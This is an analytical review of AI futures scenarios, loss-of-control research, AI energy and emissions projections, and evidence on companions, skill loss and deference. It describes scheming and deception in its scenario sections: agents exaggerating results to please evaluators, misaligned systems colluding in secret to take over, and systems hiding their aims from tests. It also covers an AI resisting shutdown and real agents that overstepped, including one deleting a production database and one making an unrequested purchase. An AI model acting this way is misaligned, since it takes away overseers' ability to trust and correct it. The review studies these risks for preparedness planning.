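The story does not explain how a rogue AI system keeps itself going, even though the Government Office for Science describes the AI systems of this world as weak at open-ended tasks and still in need of occasional human intervention. The explanation could be that these systems outperform experts in software and cybersecurity, and that only a few copies out of thousands have to survive, but readers have to work this out for themselves. The office also never says whether people regain control. Its outlook to 2040 for this scenario covers growth, jobs and rivalry between states, but does not mention the rogue systems.

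Decentralised mayhem, CFG's story about a wave of cybercrime, resembles Open Frontier but is about misuse. A company releases an open model in late 2027 with safeguards meant to survive retraining. A research collective breaks them by December, and criminals use the uncensored versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. The AI agents do what their users want, but nobody can withdraw the model once it is on the internet. Better cybersecurity would help in both stories, but arresting the culprits would help only in CFG's, because a rogue system in Open Frontier may have no human culprit.

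### Delegation without a rebellion: Transformation Economy

The AI systems in Transformation Economy mostly do what their operators want, and the scenario scores 4 for security, but people still lose influence. From 2029, AI can do most of the work of a remote employee for much less money. Firms that are slow to adopt it fall behind, which pushes others to accept the legal risks. AI agents carry out whole projects. People keep the final say on high-level strategy but override the AI less and less.

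An example with invented numbers shows why a manager might be told to override an AI system less often. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A careful manager catches 8 of the 10, but also rejects 5% of the good ones, so about 50 of the manager's 58 overrides are mistakes. Someone reviewing this record would probably tell the manager to interfere less. That is good advice if every error does about the same harm, but terrible advice if one of the ten wrong recommendations would have brought down a payment system.

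People also become less able to check AI systems' work. Entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, while experienced professionals leave the workforce. The Government Office for Science treats this as a labour-market problem, but it matters for control too, because the junior analysts whom firms do not hire in 2029 might have been able to check an AI system's analysis in 2040.

There are early signs of this kind of delegation in the real world. The office cites a study in which Britain's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools. The institute found that between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces for finance increasingly gave AI systems more autonomy, including over actions such as transferring assets. The study shows what these interfaces allow, but not how often people let an AI system move money unsupervised.

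In the outlook to 2040, fully automating AI research could suddenly produce systems that vastly outperform experts and whose reasoning people struggle to follow. The Transformation Economy scenario could then turn into something like Take-Off. But the British authors expect people to become increasingly disempowered even if the systems remain secure, because people will delegate more of the key decisions to them.

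Britain would find it as hard to recover as the small firm that let AI pay its invoices, and it would also have to deal with leading systems owned by two American companies. Delegation is also a problem in Augmented Growth, the most secure British scenario. People stay involved in most tasks, but many workers depend entirely on AI and struggle when it fails.

A scenario with no malicious actor and no AI that escapes is harder to write, but officials can do more about it because their own departments decide what to delegate to AI.

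### The "Loss of control" ending

CFG's Take-off scenario, like the British one, begins with automated research and a race with China, but it shows more of what happens inside the leading company. AI agents learn to exaggerate their results because the evaluators reward flattery. A small team becomes uneasy because the systems seem too perfect. Executives dismiss the concern, and researchers who raise questions get poor performance reviews or wait longer for security clearance. This is a better explanation of why nobody stops the system than "race pressures" alone, because readers can ask whether their own organisation would treat a doubter that way.

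By 2030, AI systems run entire organisations and people approve their recommendations. Most people have learned that the AI is nearly always right. In the ending called "Loss of control", drones kill dozens of political and corporate leaders within 24 hours in early 2032, and the new leaders all push for more robots. Most of the advanced systems turn out to have been misaligned, each with its own goals, and to have been negotiating in secret for months. They build a joint successor, which takes over. It keeps people in comfortable zones they may not leave, and by 2196 only 220 million people are alive.

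Take-Off has one leading system with hidden aims, while CFG has many systems with different aims. In CFG, the rival systems make a deal that excludes humans, rather than keeping one another in check as people sometimes hope. CFG is also clear that there is no recovery. The assassinations are its least convincing part, because systems that already run the economy and can persuade almost anyone hardly need them. Including them also makes the story easier to dismiss as a film plot.

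CFG's other ending, "The cognitive revolution", shares every event up to early 2030. The AI systems in it broadly serve human welfare, although people feel that they are no longer in control. The two endings differ in whether the systems were aligned all along, which nobody had managed to establish, and not in any human decision. Officials should therefore look at earlier choices, such as the decision to release models after only minimal safety checks, because acting in 2030 would be too late.

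### Do the stories assume too much about AI?

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that scenarios in which control over AI is lost rest on assumptions that are rarely stated. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many treat intelligence as a contest between humans and machines. A considerable share link loss of control to mental states such as consciousness or self-awareness, and tend to assume that machines will have them. Almost none discuss the chips, money and politics that AI depends on.

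The reviewers also object that dramatic stories of an AI takeover can draw the limited attention of politicians and the public away from present problems, such as the power of large technology companies or the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups.

This criticism fits the papers better than it fits the British and CFG scenarios. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024, so their sample included neither set. Both sets deal extensively with material conditions. In Open Frontier, a shortage of computing power changes which companies lead the market. CFG states its assumptions about technology, investment and politics at the start of each scenario.

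The scenarios do not require conscious machines. A chess program defends its king without feeling anything. Take-Off requires a system that steers towards an outcome its developers did not choose and keeps doing so when they try to correct it. Researchers can test for such behaviour without settling what consciousness is, although the evidence so far is limited. Transformation Economy does not require such behaviour, since people in it lose influence to systems that generally work as intended.

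The critics have a stronger case against the rapid self-improvement in Take-Off. They cite Thorstad, one of the few exceptions in their sample, who argues that accelerating growth in AI capabilities will run into resource constraints and the laws of physics. He points to slowing progress in hardware. The Government Office for Science reports that the performance of leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every ten months since 2020, so physical limits on individual chips have not yet stopped the growth of total computing power. But the office calls the growth assumptions behind its high-adoption scenarios highly uncertain and recommends more modelling. A reader who rejects those assumptions should give Take-Off less weight but can still take the other two routes seriously.

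### Building a story from a failed control loop

Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society. Safety engineers already have a method that does something close to this, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is part of a wider theory of accidents called STAMP. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* adapts STPA to AI.

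The theory treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, such as a human supervisor, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. The controller also has a "process model", which is its beliefs about how the process works. If the feedback is wrong or the beliefs are out of date, the controller can make a dangerous decision even though no part has broken.

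Take an invented example, in which an AI system balances an electricity grid and an engineer supervises it. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Here a hospital could lose power because the grid is running outside its safe limits.
2. Draw the control structure. The engineer watches a screen and can switch the grid to manual operation.
3. List the unsafe control actions. The engineer might fail to switch to manual, switch when there is no need, switch too late, or hand control back too soon.
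4. Ask why each of these would happen. The answers are called loss scenarios.

The engineer might fail to switch because the screen shows a summary that leaves out the problem. Or an update may have changed the system, while the engineer still expects it to behave as it did in tests. Or the engineer may know that the switch is necessary, but nobody on the shift can run the grid by hand any more. Any of these could be the turning point of a scenario, and none requires the AI system to have aims of its own.

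Several causes on the paper's list would fit Transformation Economy. Managers may relax safety rules after a quiet period that was only luck. They may also refuse to take a system offline, even though they see that they should, because their income or reputation depends on it. In a more awkward case, the AI system understands the purpose of the operation better than its controller and ignores a command that would have caused an accident. An official who treats every refusal as a loss of control would misread this case.

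Control often weakens well before it fails. Nancy Leveson, whose work is the basis of the method, found that organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong. Weaknesses accumulate until some event exposes several of them at once, and investigators then mistakenly concentrate on the event. A scenario writer can therefore start the decline early and keep the trigger small.

The paper analyses only a simple arrangement in which people supervise a system that contains AI. It does not cover interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves or systems without a single controller. Open Frontier and Take-Off depend on these features, so for now the method suits stories of gradual delegation best.

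*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an AI company. The trouble in Take-Off would begin in a similar place, since such an agent can change the company's code and perhaps influence how the company trains and tests its models. The paper does not try to calculate a probability, because there is no agreed way to break loss of control into measurable steps and no past catastrophe from which to estimate.

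Carlucci and colleagues assembled a model of a generic company from safety frameworks, laws and other public documents, and looked for gaps. They found a named controller with the authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but none with the authority to reduce it. They also could not find out who decides to pause a system or who is responsible for reporting incidents. They acknowledge that companies may have such people without disclosing it. Still, the gap suggests that nobody might stop a system in time simply because everyone thinks it is somebody else's job.

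### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out how much damage people have in mind when they write about loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for the team to estimate its economic cost.

The team placed these 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is the number of people affected and how badly they suffer. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. From this they derived three degrees:

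| Degree | What happens | Approximate cost | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the other two | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent damage, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 American government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The team adjusted that figure for inflation. The eight bounded scenarios are two disruptions of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation. All four strict scenarios end in extinction.

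The positions on the graph come from a logarithmic formula, where *D* is the cost in dollars:

score = 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1.4 billion gives a score of 62. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion and scores 71, and extinction scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds only about seven points, so the gap between 71 and 100 represents an 18,000-fold difference in cost. A reader who overlooks the graph's scale could easily think the scenarios are much closer in cost than they are.

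A more serious problem is that the team used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because the scenarios gave too little detail to estimate them separately. Both axes therefore show the same quantity. The graph can't distinguish a terrible but brief disaster from a mild condition that nobody can reverse, and gradual delegation might be such a condition. The three degrees are still useful as vocabulary, but the graph adds little to them.

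They also fit the stories in this section unevenly. The service outages in Open Frontier would count as bounded loss of control if they cost enough. Transformation Economy falls outside the scheme because Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment as too uncertain. CFG's ending is a borderline case. Humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, which fits the broader idea of existential catastrophe that the team used for its upper boundary.

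Take-Off in 2030 is the strangest case because the system has not yet caused a disaster whose cost anyone could estimate. It better fits what the team calls a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it.

The real incidents the team discusses are far smaller than those in any of the scenarios. A coding system deleted a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that can use websites, bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues class both as deviations and argue that they should not count as loss of control, partly because none of the 12 scenarios describes anything so minor. This is weak evidence because people seldom write scenarios about small mishaps.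 Their better argument is that the EU's Code of Practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the European market. They also accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

Small incidents do not show that the larger scenarios are far-fetched. In its June 2026 assessment, the Government Office for Science wrote that no known method makes AI models reliably follow their operators' intentions. It expected AI to reach human-level ability in dangerous fields such as cyberattack before a robust solution was found. Take-Off starts from the same two conditions, but it also depends on the race, the successful deception and the decision to hand over critical systems.

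### What preparedness planners can take from the stories

Experts disagree on which abilities would allow an AI system to cause a loss of control, and at what level those abilities become dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend starting with what people give the system. Organisations should consider keeping AI out of some high-stakes settings, and elsewhere give it only the tools and permissions a task requires. Governments should have emergency plans that are easy to activate.

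The team thinks that society will probably reach a state of vulnerability unless it manages the pressure to give AI more access. From then on, preparedness would mean preventing a trigger indefinitely. Even a complete solution to misalignment would not be enough, since systems could still malfunction. The team gives no probabilities, but the point about malfunctions is hard to dispute. The advice on permissions has a weakness, because limits on access work only if somebody can enforce them against competitive pressure. In the Take-Off and Transformation Economy scenarios, people knowingly give AI systems a great deal of power because a rival will otherwise get ahead.

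A 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness, quoted by Stix and colleagues, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition is practical for emergency planners because they can respond to a failure of oversight before anyone knows whether the cause is misalignment, sabotage or a bug.

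"CyberChain Reaction", a bounded scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, shows what the response might involve. An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and work at hospitals and ports slows almost to a halt. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Hospital managers who read this scenario should ask who has the authority to disconnect the hospital's computers, and how long staff could treat patients without them.

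Planners also need to know what to watch for. The Government Office for Science tells users of its scenarios to ask what they would measure to find out which scenario is developing. For gradual delegation, much of this is easy to count. A department can record how often its staff override an AI system, how many of them could still do the work without it, and when they last tried to. For rogue open models, it could track how many systems have escaped their operators' control and how long it took to shut them down.

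Hidden aims are much harder to monitor, because a system that conceals them would behave well whenever it expected a test. The people around the system may reveal more. In CFG's story, safety researchers lose influence or leave, a whistleblower is smeared in a coordinated campaign, and the company stops releasing its best model to the public. A government could notice all of this even if it could not read the system's reasoning, though none of it would prove that the system is misaligned.

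## Asking what AI does to energy use and climate

Energy planners also write scenarios about AI, but theirs are mostly about quantities. The planners estimate how much electricity and water AI will use, how much carbon it will emit, and how much it could cut emissions in the rest of the economy. Analysts need different methods to estimate those cuts than to estimate AI's own resource use and emissions.

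To answer the first question, the analyst multiplies the number of servers by the power each one draws and the hours it runs, then adds cooling and other overheads. In principle, somebody could check this total against electricity meters. Multiplying it by the litres of water used per unit of electricity gives total water use, although a world total is little help in predicting whether one dry district will run short. The electricity total is still rough because companies disclose so little. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) had to estimate the electricity use of Amazon's data centres from figures on their water use.

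The second question requires a comparison with a world without AI, which nobody can measure. Suppose an office building used 100 megawatt-hours for heating last winter and 80 this winter, after its owner installed an AI control system. If milder weather explains 12 megawatt-hours of the drop and an ordinary timer would have saved another 5, the AI saved 3, though the vendor might claim all 20.

### Four cases for data-centre electricity

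The best-known answer to the first question is a set of four cases in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of an April 2025 special report. The cases start from 2024, when data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The figures cover all data centres, including those that store photos or run online shops.

| Case | Assumptions | TWh in 2030 | TWh in 2035 |
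|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI; supply bottlenecks ease | About 1,250 | Over 1,700 |
| Base | Shipments of servers follow industry projections, within supply limits | 945 | About 1,200 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI as in Base; better software, chips and buildings | Below Base | About 970 |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption; local bottlenecks and tight supply chains | About 700 | About 700 |

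The Lift-Off figure for 2030 is three times the 2024 level because the agency described that case as a tripling. In Headwinds, consumption levels off after 2030 because more efficient equipment offsets most of the growth in use.

The Base Case is close to a forecast because the agency calls it its central projection, but the agency gives it no probability. The other three show how much the result changes under different assumptions. None of them has much of a story or describes anyone winning a race or losing control.

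In its April 2026 update, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA put the Base Case at about 950 TWh in 2030. It moved Lift-Off closer to Base in the near term, left the two lower cases largely unchanged, and said that growth after 2030 could be higher than it had expected. Its newest projection, in the *World Energy Outlook 2026* published in November, has data centres using 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

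The new figure belongs to a different set of scenarios from the Base Case, so it is not quite a revision of it. Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that the outlook's main scenarios differ in the energy and climate policies they assume. The 1,000 TWh comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. The Current Policies Scenario includes only those already in law or in force. A third scenario uses backcasting, starting from warming of 1.5°C in 2100 and working back to what governments and companies would have to do.

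The central projection for 2030 has therefore risen by only about 6% in nineteen months, although AI improved greatly in that time and technology companies announced large increases in spending. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, in line with the agency's projections. This is modest evidence that its method is sound and not too cautious.

### Why the cases differ so much

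By 2035, consumption in the highest case is about 2.4 times that in the lowest. Part of the reason is that consumption depends on both the energy each task takes and the number and kind of tasks people ask for, and these are changing very fast in opposite directions. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the April report, says that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that newer uses, such as generating video or running agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

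A hypothetical user who used to send 100 text queries a day now gives an agent one job a day that takes 500 times as much energy as a query, so the user's energy consumption has risen fivefold. If efficiency then improves tenfold, consumption falls to half its original level. If the user responds by running twenty agents, it rises to ten times the original level. Such assumptions can change the total greatly, which is a good reason for the agency to count servers instead of guessing at queries.

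Companies also have to get the servers built and connected. According to the IEA, analysts think the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, can support at most about 25 gigawatts (GW) of new AI servers a year through 2027. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines take around five, and a grid connection can take five to ten. A gas turbine ordered in June 2026, when the British government published its scenarios, might not arrive until after the scenarios end in 2030.

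Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site with gas. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of this capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. This is expensive because AI servers draw power unevenly, so operators have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs.

Estimates that ignore these limits can be alarmingly high. By January 2026, large users, most of them probably data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 GW to the Texas grid, where demand has never exceeded 85 GW. If all of them ran at full power all year, they would use about 2,000 TWh, twice what the agency expects for every data centre in the world in 2030. Many of these projects will never be built, and those that are will not run at full power. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* puts the world's existing data-centre capacity at 120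 GW, which at full power would use about 1,050 TWh a year, roughly double what data centres actually use.

### From electricity to carbon

The same electricity can produce very different emissions. The simplest formula is

emissions = electricity × fossil share × emissions per unit of fossil power

Gas-fired power stations emit roughly 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and coal-fired ones roughly 0.9 kg. One kilogram per kilowatt-hour is the same as one million tonnes per terawatt-hour, so the sum is easy. Mint reports that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal about half in China. If everything else on both grids emitted nothing, which is slightly too kind to both, 100 TWh would produce:

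- United States: 100 × 0.60 × 0.4 = 24 million tonnes
- China: 100 × 0.50 × 0.9 = 45 million tonnes

So moving a data centre from one country to the other changes its emissions by a factor of almost two, nearly as much as electricity use differs between Headwinds and Lift-Off.

These are averages, and a new data centre may cause more emissions per kilowatt-hour than the average. If the American grid met all of the extra 100 TWh by burning more gas, emissions would be 40 million tonnes rather than 24. Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030* gives the agency's 2025 estimates for emissions in 2035 as 300 million tonnes in the Base Case and up to 500 million in Lift-Off. Compared with the Base Case, Lift-Off adds about 500 TWh and up to 200 million tonnes. That is up to 0.4 kg for each extra kilowatt-hour, about the same as for electricity from gas, while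 the Base Case average is 0.25 kg.

This is probably because renewables meet a smaller share of the growth in demand when demand grows faster. In the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, they meet at least 55% of the growth to 2030 in the two slower cases, but around 50% in the Base Case.

The central estimate for 2035 has since risen to about 350 million tonnes, which is double today's level but would still be only about 2% of emissions from the world's power sector. Mint reports a 70% increase in emissions by 2030. Because electricity use would double over the same period, emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15%, far too little to offset the growth in use.

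The effects are also more concentrated than global shares suggest. Data centres account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030 but, according to the IEA, nearly half of the growth in US demand. People who live near data centres care more about the local effects than about the 2% global share. In the second quarter of 2025, US projects worth an estimated $98 billion were blocked or delayed amid concerns about their local impact.

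### What AI might save elsewhere

The agency estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, or three times what all data centres would use in the Base Case.

The emissions avoided depend on which kind of energy people save. If it were all natural gas, which releases about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide per exajoule, the savings would avoid some 730 million tonnes. About half of the savings would have to be achieved to offset the 350 million tonnes from data centres. If the energy were all coal, less than a third would be enough. If it were all solar power, the savings would avoid hardly any emissions.

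The estimate also depends on companies overcoming the barriers to wider use, which the agency's evidence suggests will be slow. Energy companies in its survey named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. Policies on open electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. The 13 exajoules are better read as an upper limit for today's known uses than as a forecast.

AI can also raise energy use outside data centres. If it makes economies grow faster, people will buy and make more things. The IEA estimates that this could add 1% to 4% to global energy demand in 2035. The three effects are of similar size:

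| Effect on world energy use in 2035 | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres, Base Case | +1% |
| Faster economic growth from AI | +1% to +4% |
| Known energy-saving uses, if barriers fall | −3% |

The estimates overlap and have slightly different baselines, so their total is only a rough guide. It ranges from a small net saving, if growth is modest and all the savings happen, to an increase of about 5%, if growth is strong and none of them do. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether AI will raise or lower energy use, let alone emissions. AI also helps companies find and produce oil and gas, and the resulting emissions should be subtracted from any estimate of the emissions AI avoids.

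The savings also do not justify every data centre. A program that tunes a furnace may need very little computing, so a factory could get most of the benefit without video generators and chatbots. A fair comparison would weigh the energy each kind of AI uses against the energy it saves.

The savings are largest where companies let AI run factories and power grids, which is also how people come to depend on systems they can no longer oversee. The agency notes that a more digital energy sector has new vulnerabilities, but it does not subtract the savings people might give up to keep manual control. An energy ministry that counts on the full 3% is therefore assuming that companies will hand a good deal of control to AI.

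### AI in climate scenarios

Climate researchers have a standard set of scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which vary factors such as population, economic growth and cooperation between countries. These date from the 2010s, before the current AI boom. In a 2024 commentary in *Nature*, "Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?", Amy Luers and colleagues called for scenarios showing how the spread of AI could affect the climate under a range of assumptions.

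The agency has since supplied parts of this: cases for data centres, an estimate of savings, and a model of AI-driven growth made with the OECD. It mostly presents them separately, but a full scenario would have to link them, because the wide adoption that produces the savings also requires servers and speeds up growth. The agency also found that energy policy and energy technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does, so a climate scenario that varied only AI would leave out the larger influences.

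### Climate in AI scenarios

Climate is not among the six British uncertainties or the Centre for Future Generations' nine questions. Energy appears in the British set as a limit on computing power, which could slow progress in AI, and as a public concern, which could slow its adoption. Such a limit on computing power is realistic. In 2026 the conflict in the Middle East temporarily cut off about a third of the world's production of helium, which chip factories need for cooling. Conflict similarly disrupts computing power in the British scenario Open Frontier.

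The Government Office for Science deliberately left out climate. It chose the factors it considered most influential in shaping AI itself by 2030, so its list covers technology, markets and politics. Emissions are mostly a consequence of these and will do most of their damage after 2030. The office encourages each department to work out what the scenarios would mean for its own area, which leaves climate to the departments responsible for it.

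The scores don't give those departments enough information. They could reasonably pair Slow Burn with Headwinds and Take-Off with Lift-Off, but High Efficiency has no counterpart, because none of the six uncertainties measures how much energy AI needs for a given task. Two worlds could have identical scores and very different emissions, depending on how efficient the chips are and whether the data centres run on coal or wind. The scenarios also don't include a government restricting data centres to meet a climate target, unless the user adds this.

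The two sets also make different policy assumptions, which matters when combining them. The British scenarios are policy-off, but the 1,000 TWh figure comes from a scenario that includes policies not yet in force, possibly British ones. The Current Policies Scenario is the closer match for a department that wants to see what its own new policy would change.

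## Asking how people will live with AI systems

The British scenarios leave most of AI's social effects, as well as its effects on the climate, for the departments using the scenarios to work out. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its six uncertainties do not explicitly focus on society, and suggests that policymakers themselves develop subjects such as loneliness, job quality and engagement in education. Social effects still appear in the stories, usually in a sentence or two about adoption or jobs.

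One question is whether people will prefer AI companions (chatbots they use for friendship, emotional support or romance) to human friends. Others are whether people will lose the skills they hand over to AI, defer to its advice, or come to believe that AI systems are conscious and deserve rights.

| Question | Scenario and capability score | Situation in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Companions | Slow Burn, 1 | Many young people depend on AI for friendship, therapy and romance, and are less motivated to form human relationships |
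| Companions | Take-Off, 5 | Many young people prefer AI to human friends, which damages social trust and psychological well-being |
| Skills | Augmented Growth, 3 | Many workers' cognitive skills waste away, a particular worry in high-stakes industries |
| Advice | Take-Off, 5 | People talk to AI for hours a day and depend heavily on its advice |
| Consciousness | Take-Off, 5 | Some people argue for AI rights because they think machines are conscious |

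Dependence on AI companions appears in the scenarios with the least and the most capable AI, so this harm does not require more powerful AI. A health ministry that plans for it only in the Take-Off scenario would act too late. The office does not mention companions in the three scenarios in between, but it warns that a point it raises in one scenario may apply to all of them.

Slow Burn also has the lowest possible score for adoption. That score mostly reflects how much businesses use AI and how much autonomy people give it, so it can be low in a country where many teenagers confide in a chatbot every night. Anyone who uses adoption scores to find scenarios in which people depend on AI will miss this one.

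### Companions and loneliness

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, carried out for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 4,000 adults to find them, according to Newsday. These users make up 27% of adult internet users, but the definition is broad enough to include people who use a chatbot to amuse themselves, which 66% of the group had done in the previous six months. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when they felt lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of all adult internet users.

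The survey also asked whether people would rather talk to AI or to friends and family, which is almost exactly the question the British scenarios raise. Of these users, 59% would rather talk to friends and family, 27% value both about equally and 11% would rather talk to AI. The last group is about 3% of adult internet users, a small share but still several million people. People aged 30 to 49 were about as likely to use AI this way as people under 30 (38% and 36%), although both British scenarios single out the young. The survey did not cover anyone under 18.

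It is harder to find out whether AI companions make people lonelier, because lonely people are more likely to seek them out. Comparing users with non-users would therefore make companions look harmful even if they had no effect. A randomised trial avoids this problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one by Guingrich and Graziano, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The researchers found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

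This is good evidence against large, rapid harm to the average user, but not against much else. With about 90 people in each group, such a trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people normally differ from one another). It would probably miss a much smaller effect. If companions made one user in twenty lonelier by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would move by only 0.025 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 50,000 people to detect that reliably.

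Three weeks is also a short time in a relationship. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI companions relieved loneliness temporarily, especially when users felt heard, but continued use could deepen their disconnection from people offline. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. This does not prove that companionship lowers well-being, since people who are already withdrawing from others may keep a companion longest.

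Polls on how people think chatbots affect them give conflicting results. Verasight, a polling firm, asked two similar questions on the same day in May 2026, each to about 500 American adults. In *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 10% said chatbots had eased their loneliness and 5% said they had made it worse. In *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), 10% reported an improvement and 16% a decline. The share who said they had never used a chatbot also differed: it was 40% in the first poll but 26% in the second. The margins of error are below five points, so chance is unlikely to explain this gap. Either the samples differed or people read the questions differently, and it would be unwise to rely on either result.

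People also tend to be more positive about AI in their own lives than about AI in society. The MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) reports that 67% of 1,025 Americans felt AI had a positive influence on their personal lives, while about 4% felt it had a negative one. Yet a majority of the companion users in Rainie and Husser's survey expect AI to deepen isolation and loneliness. Both views could be right if the harm is slow or falls mainly on a minority, roughly as in Slow Burn.

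### Skills that people hand over

The evidence on skills is stronger, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes an experiment in which 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Researchers randomly gave 191 of them an AI assistant, which would supply a solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems. The people who had used the assistant did worse and were less persistent than those who had worked without it.

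Results from other trials are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them, including one by Shen and Tamkin on professional software engineers and one by Contractor and Reyes that ended in a supervised test. The last column of this table converts each result to a rank, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Trial | Result without AI | The average AI user would score |
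|---|---|---|
| Several trials with 1,222 people in all, apparently including the one on fractions | 0.42 standard deviations worse | Below 66% of the comparison group |
| Shen and Tamkin: engineers learning a new software library | 17% lower quiz score, or 0.74 standard deviations | Below 77% |
| Contractor and Reyes: 211 people | 0.27 standard deviations better | Above 61% |

In a fourth trial, with 117 people, ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

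What people ask the AI to do may explain the conflict. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, people who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because participants chose how to use the AI, and keener students may be more likely to ask for explanations. Similarly, in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse after losing it, but weaker puzzlers may have asked more often.

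If the explanation is right, the British adoption score measures the wrong thing for this purpose. Two countries could use AI equally often, but people would lose many skills only in the country whose schools and employers encourage them to ask for finished answers.

These trials also differ from the story in Augmented Growth, where the worry is about experienced workers who lose what they already know. The trials mostly test whether people learn something new, or how they perform minutes after losing help.

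The best-known evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of examinations that experienced doctors carried out without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it for routine use. The share in which the doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

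Critics have good reasons to doubt that AI caused the drop. The researchers did not assign anyone at random, they studied only 19 doctors, and the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths they have. The number of growths per examination and the detection of advanced ones did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this type of AI did not improve detection.

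The skill atrophy in Augmented Growth is plausible, but there is little field evidence for it. It also need not matter for every skill. A doctor working with an AI system may do better than the doctor ever did alone, and then the loss shows only when the system fails or somebody has to check its work. A department that uses the scenario should therefore list the skills its staff would need in those situations. These skills also keep gradual delegation from turning into lost control.

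### Asking for advice and deferring to it

Among the users in Rainie and Husser's survey, 53% turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 11% have used it to explore how to vote. 46% have complete trust or a lot of trust in the information and advice they get. These figures don't show that users defer to AI, since someone can ask a chatbot whether to leave a job and then do the opposite of what it advises.

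To measure deference, researchers have to give people wrong advice and see who follows it. In the data-labelling experiment, people left more of the AI's errors uncorrected when correcting them took effort. This suggests that people can defer to an AI out of convenience, even when they don't particularly trust it.

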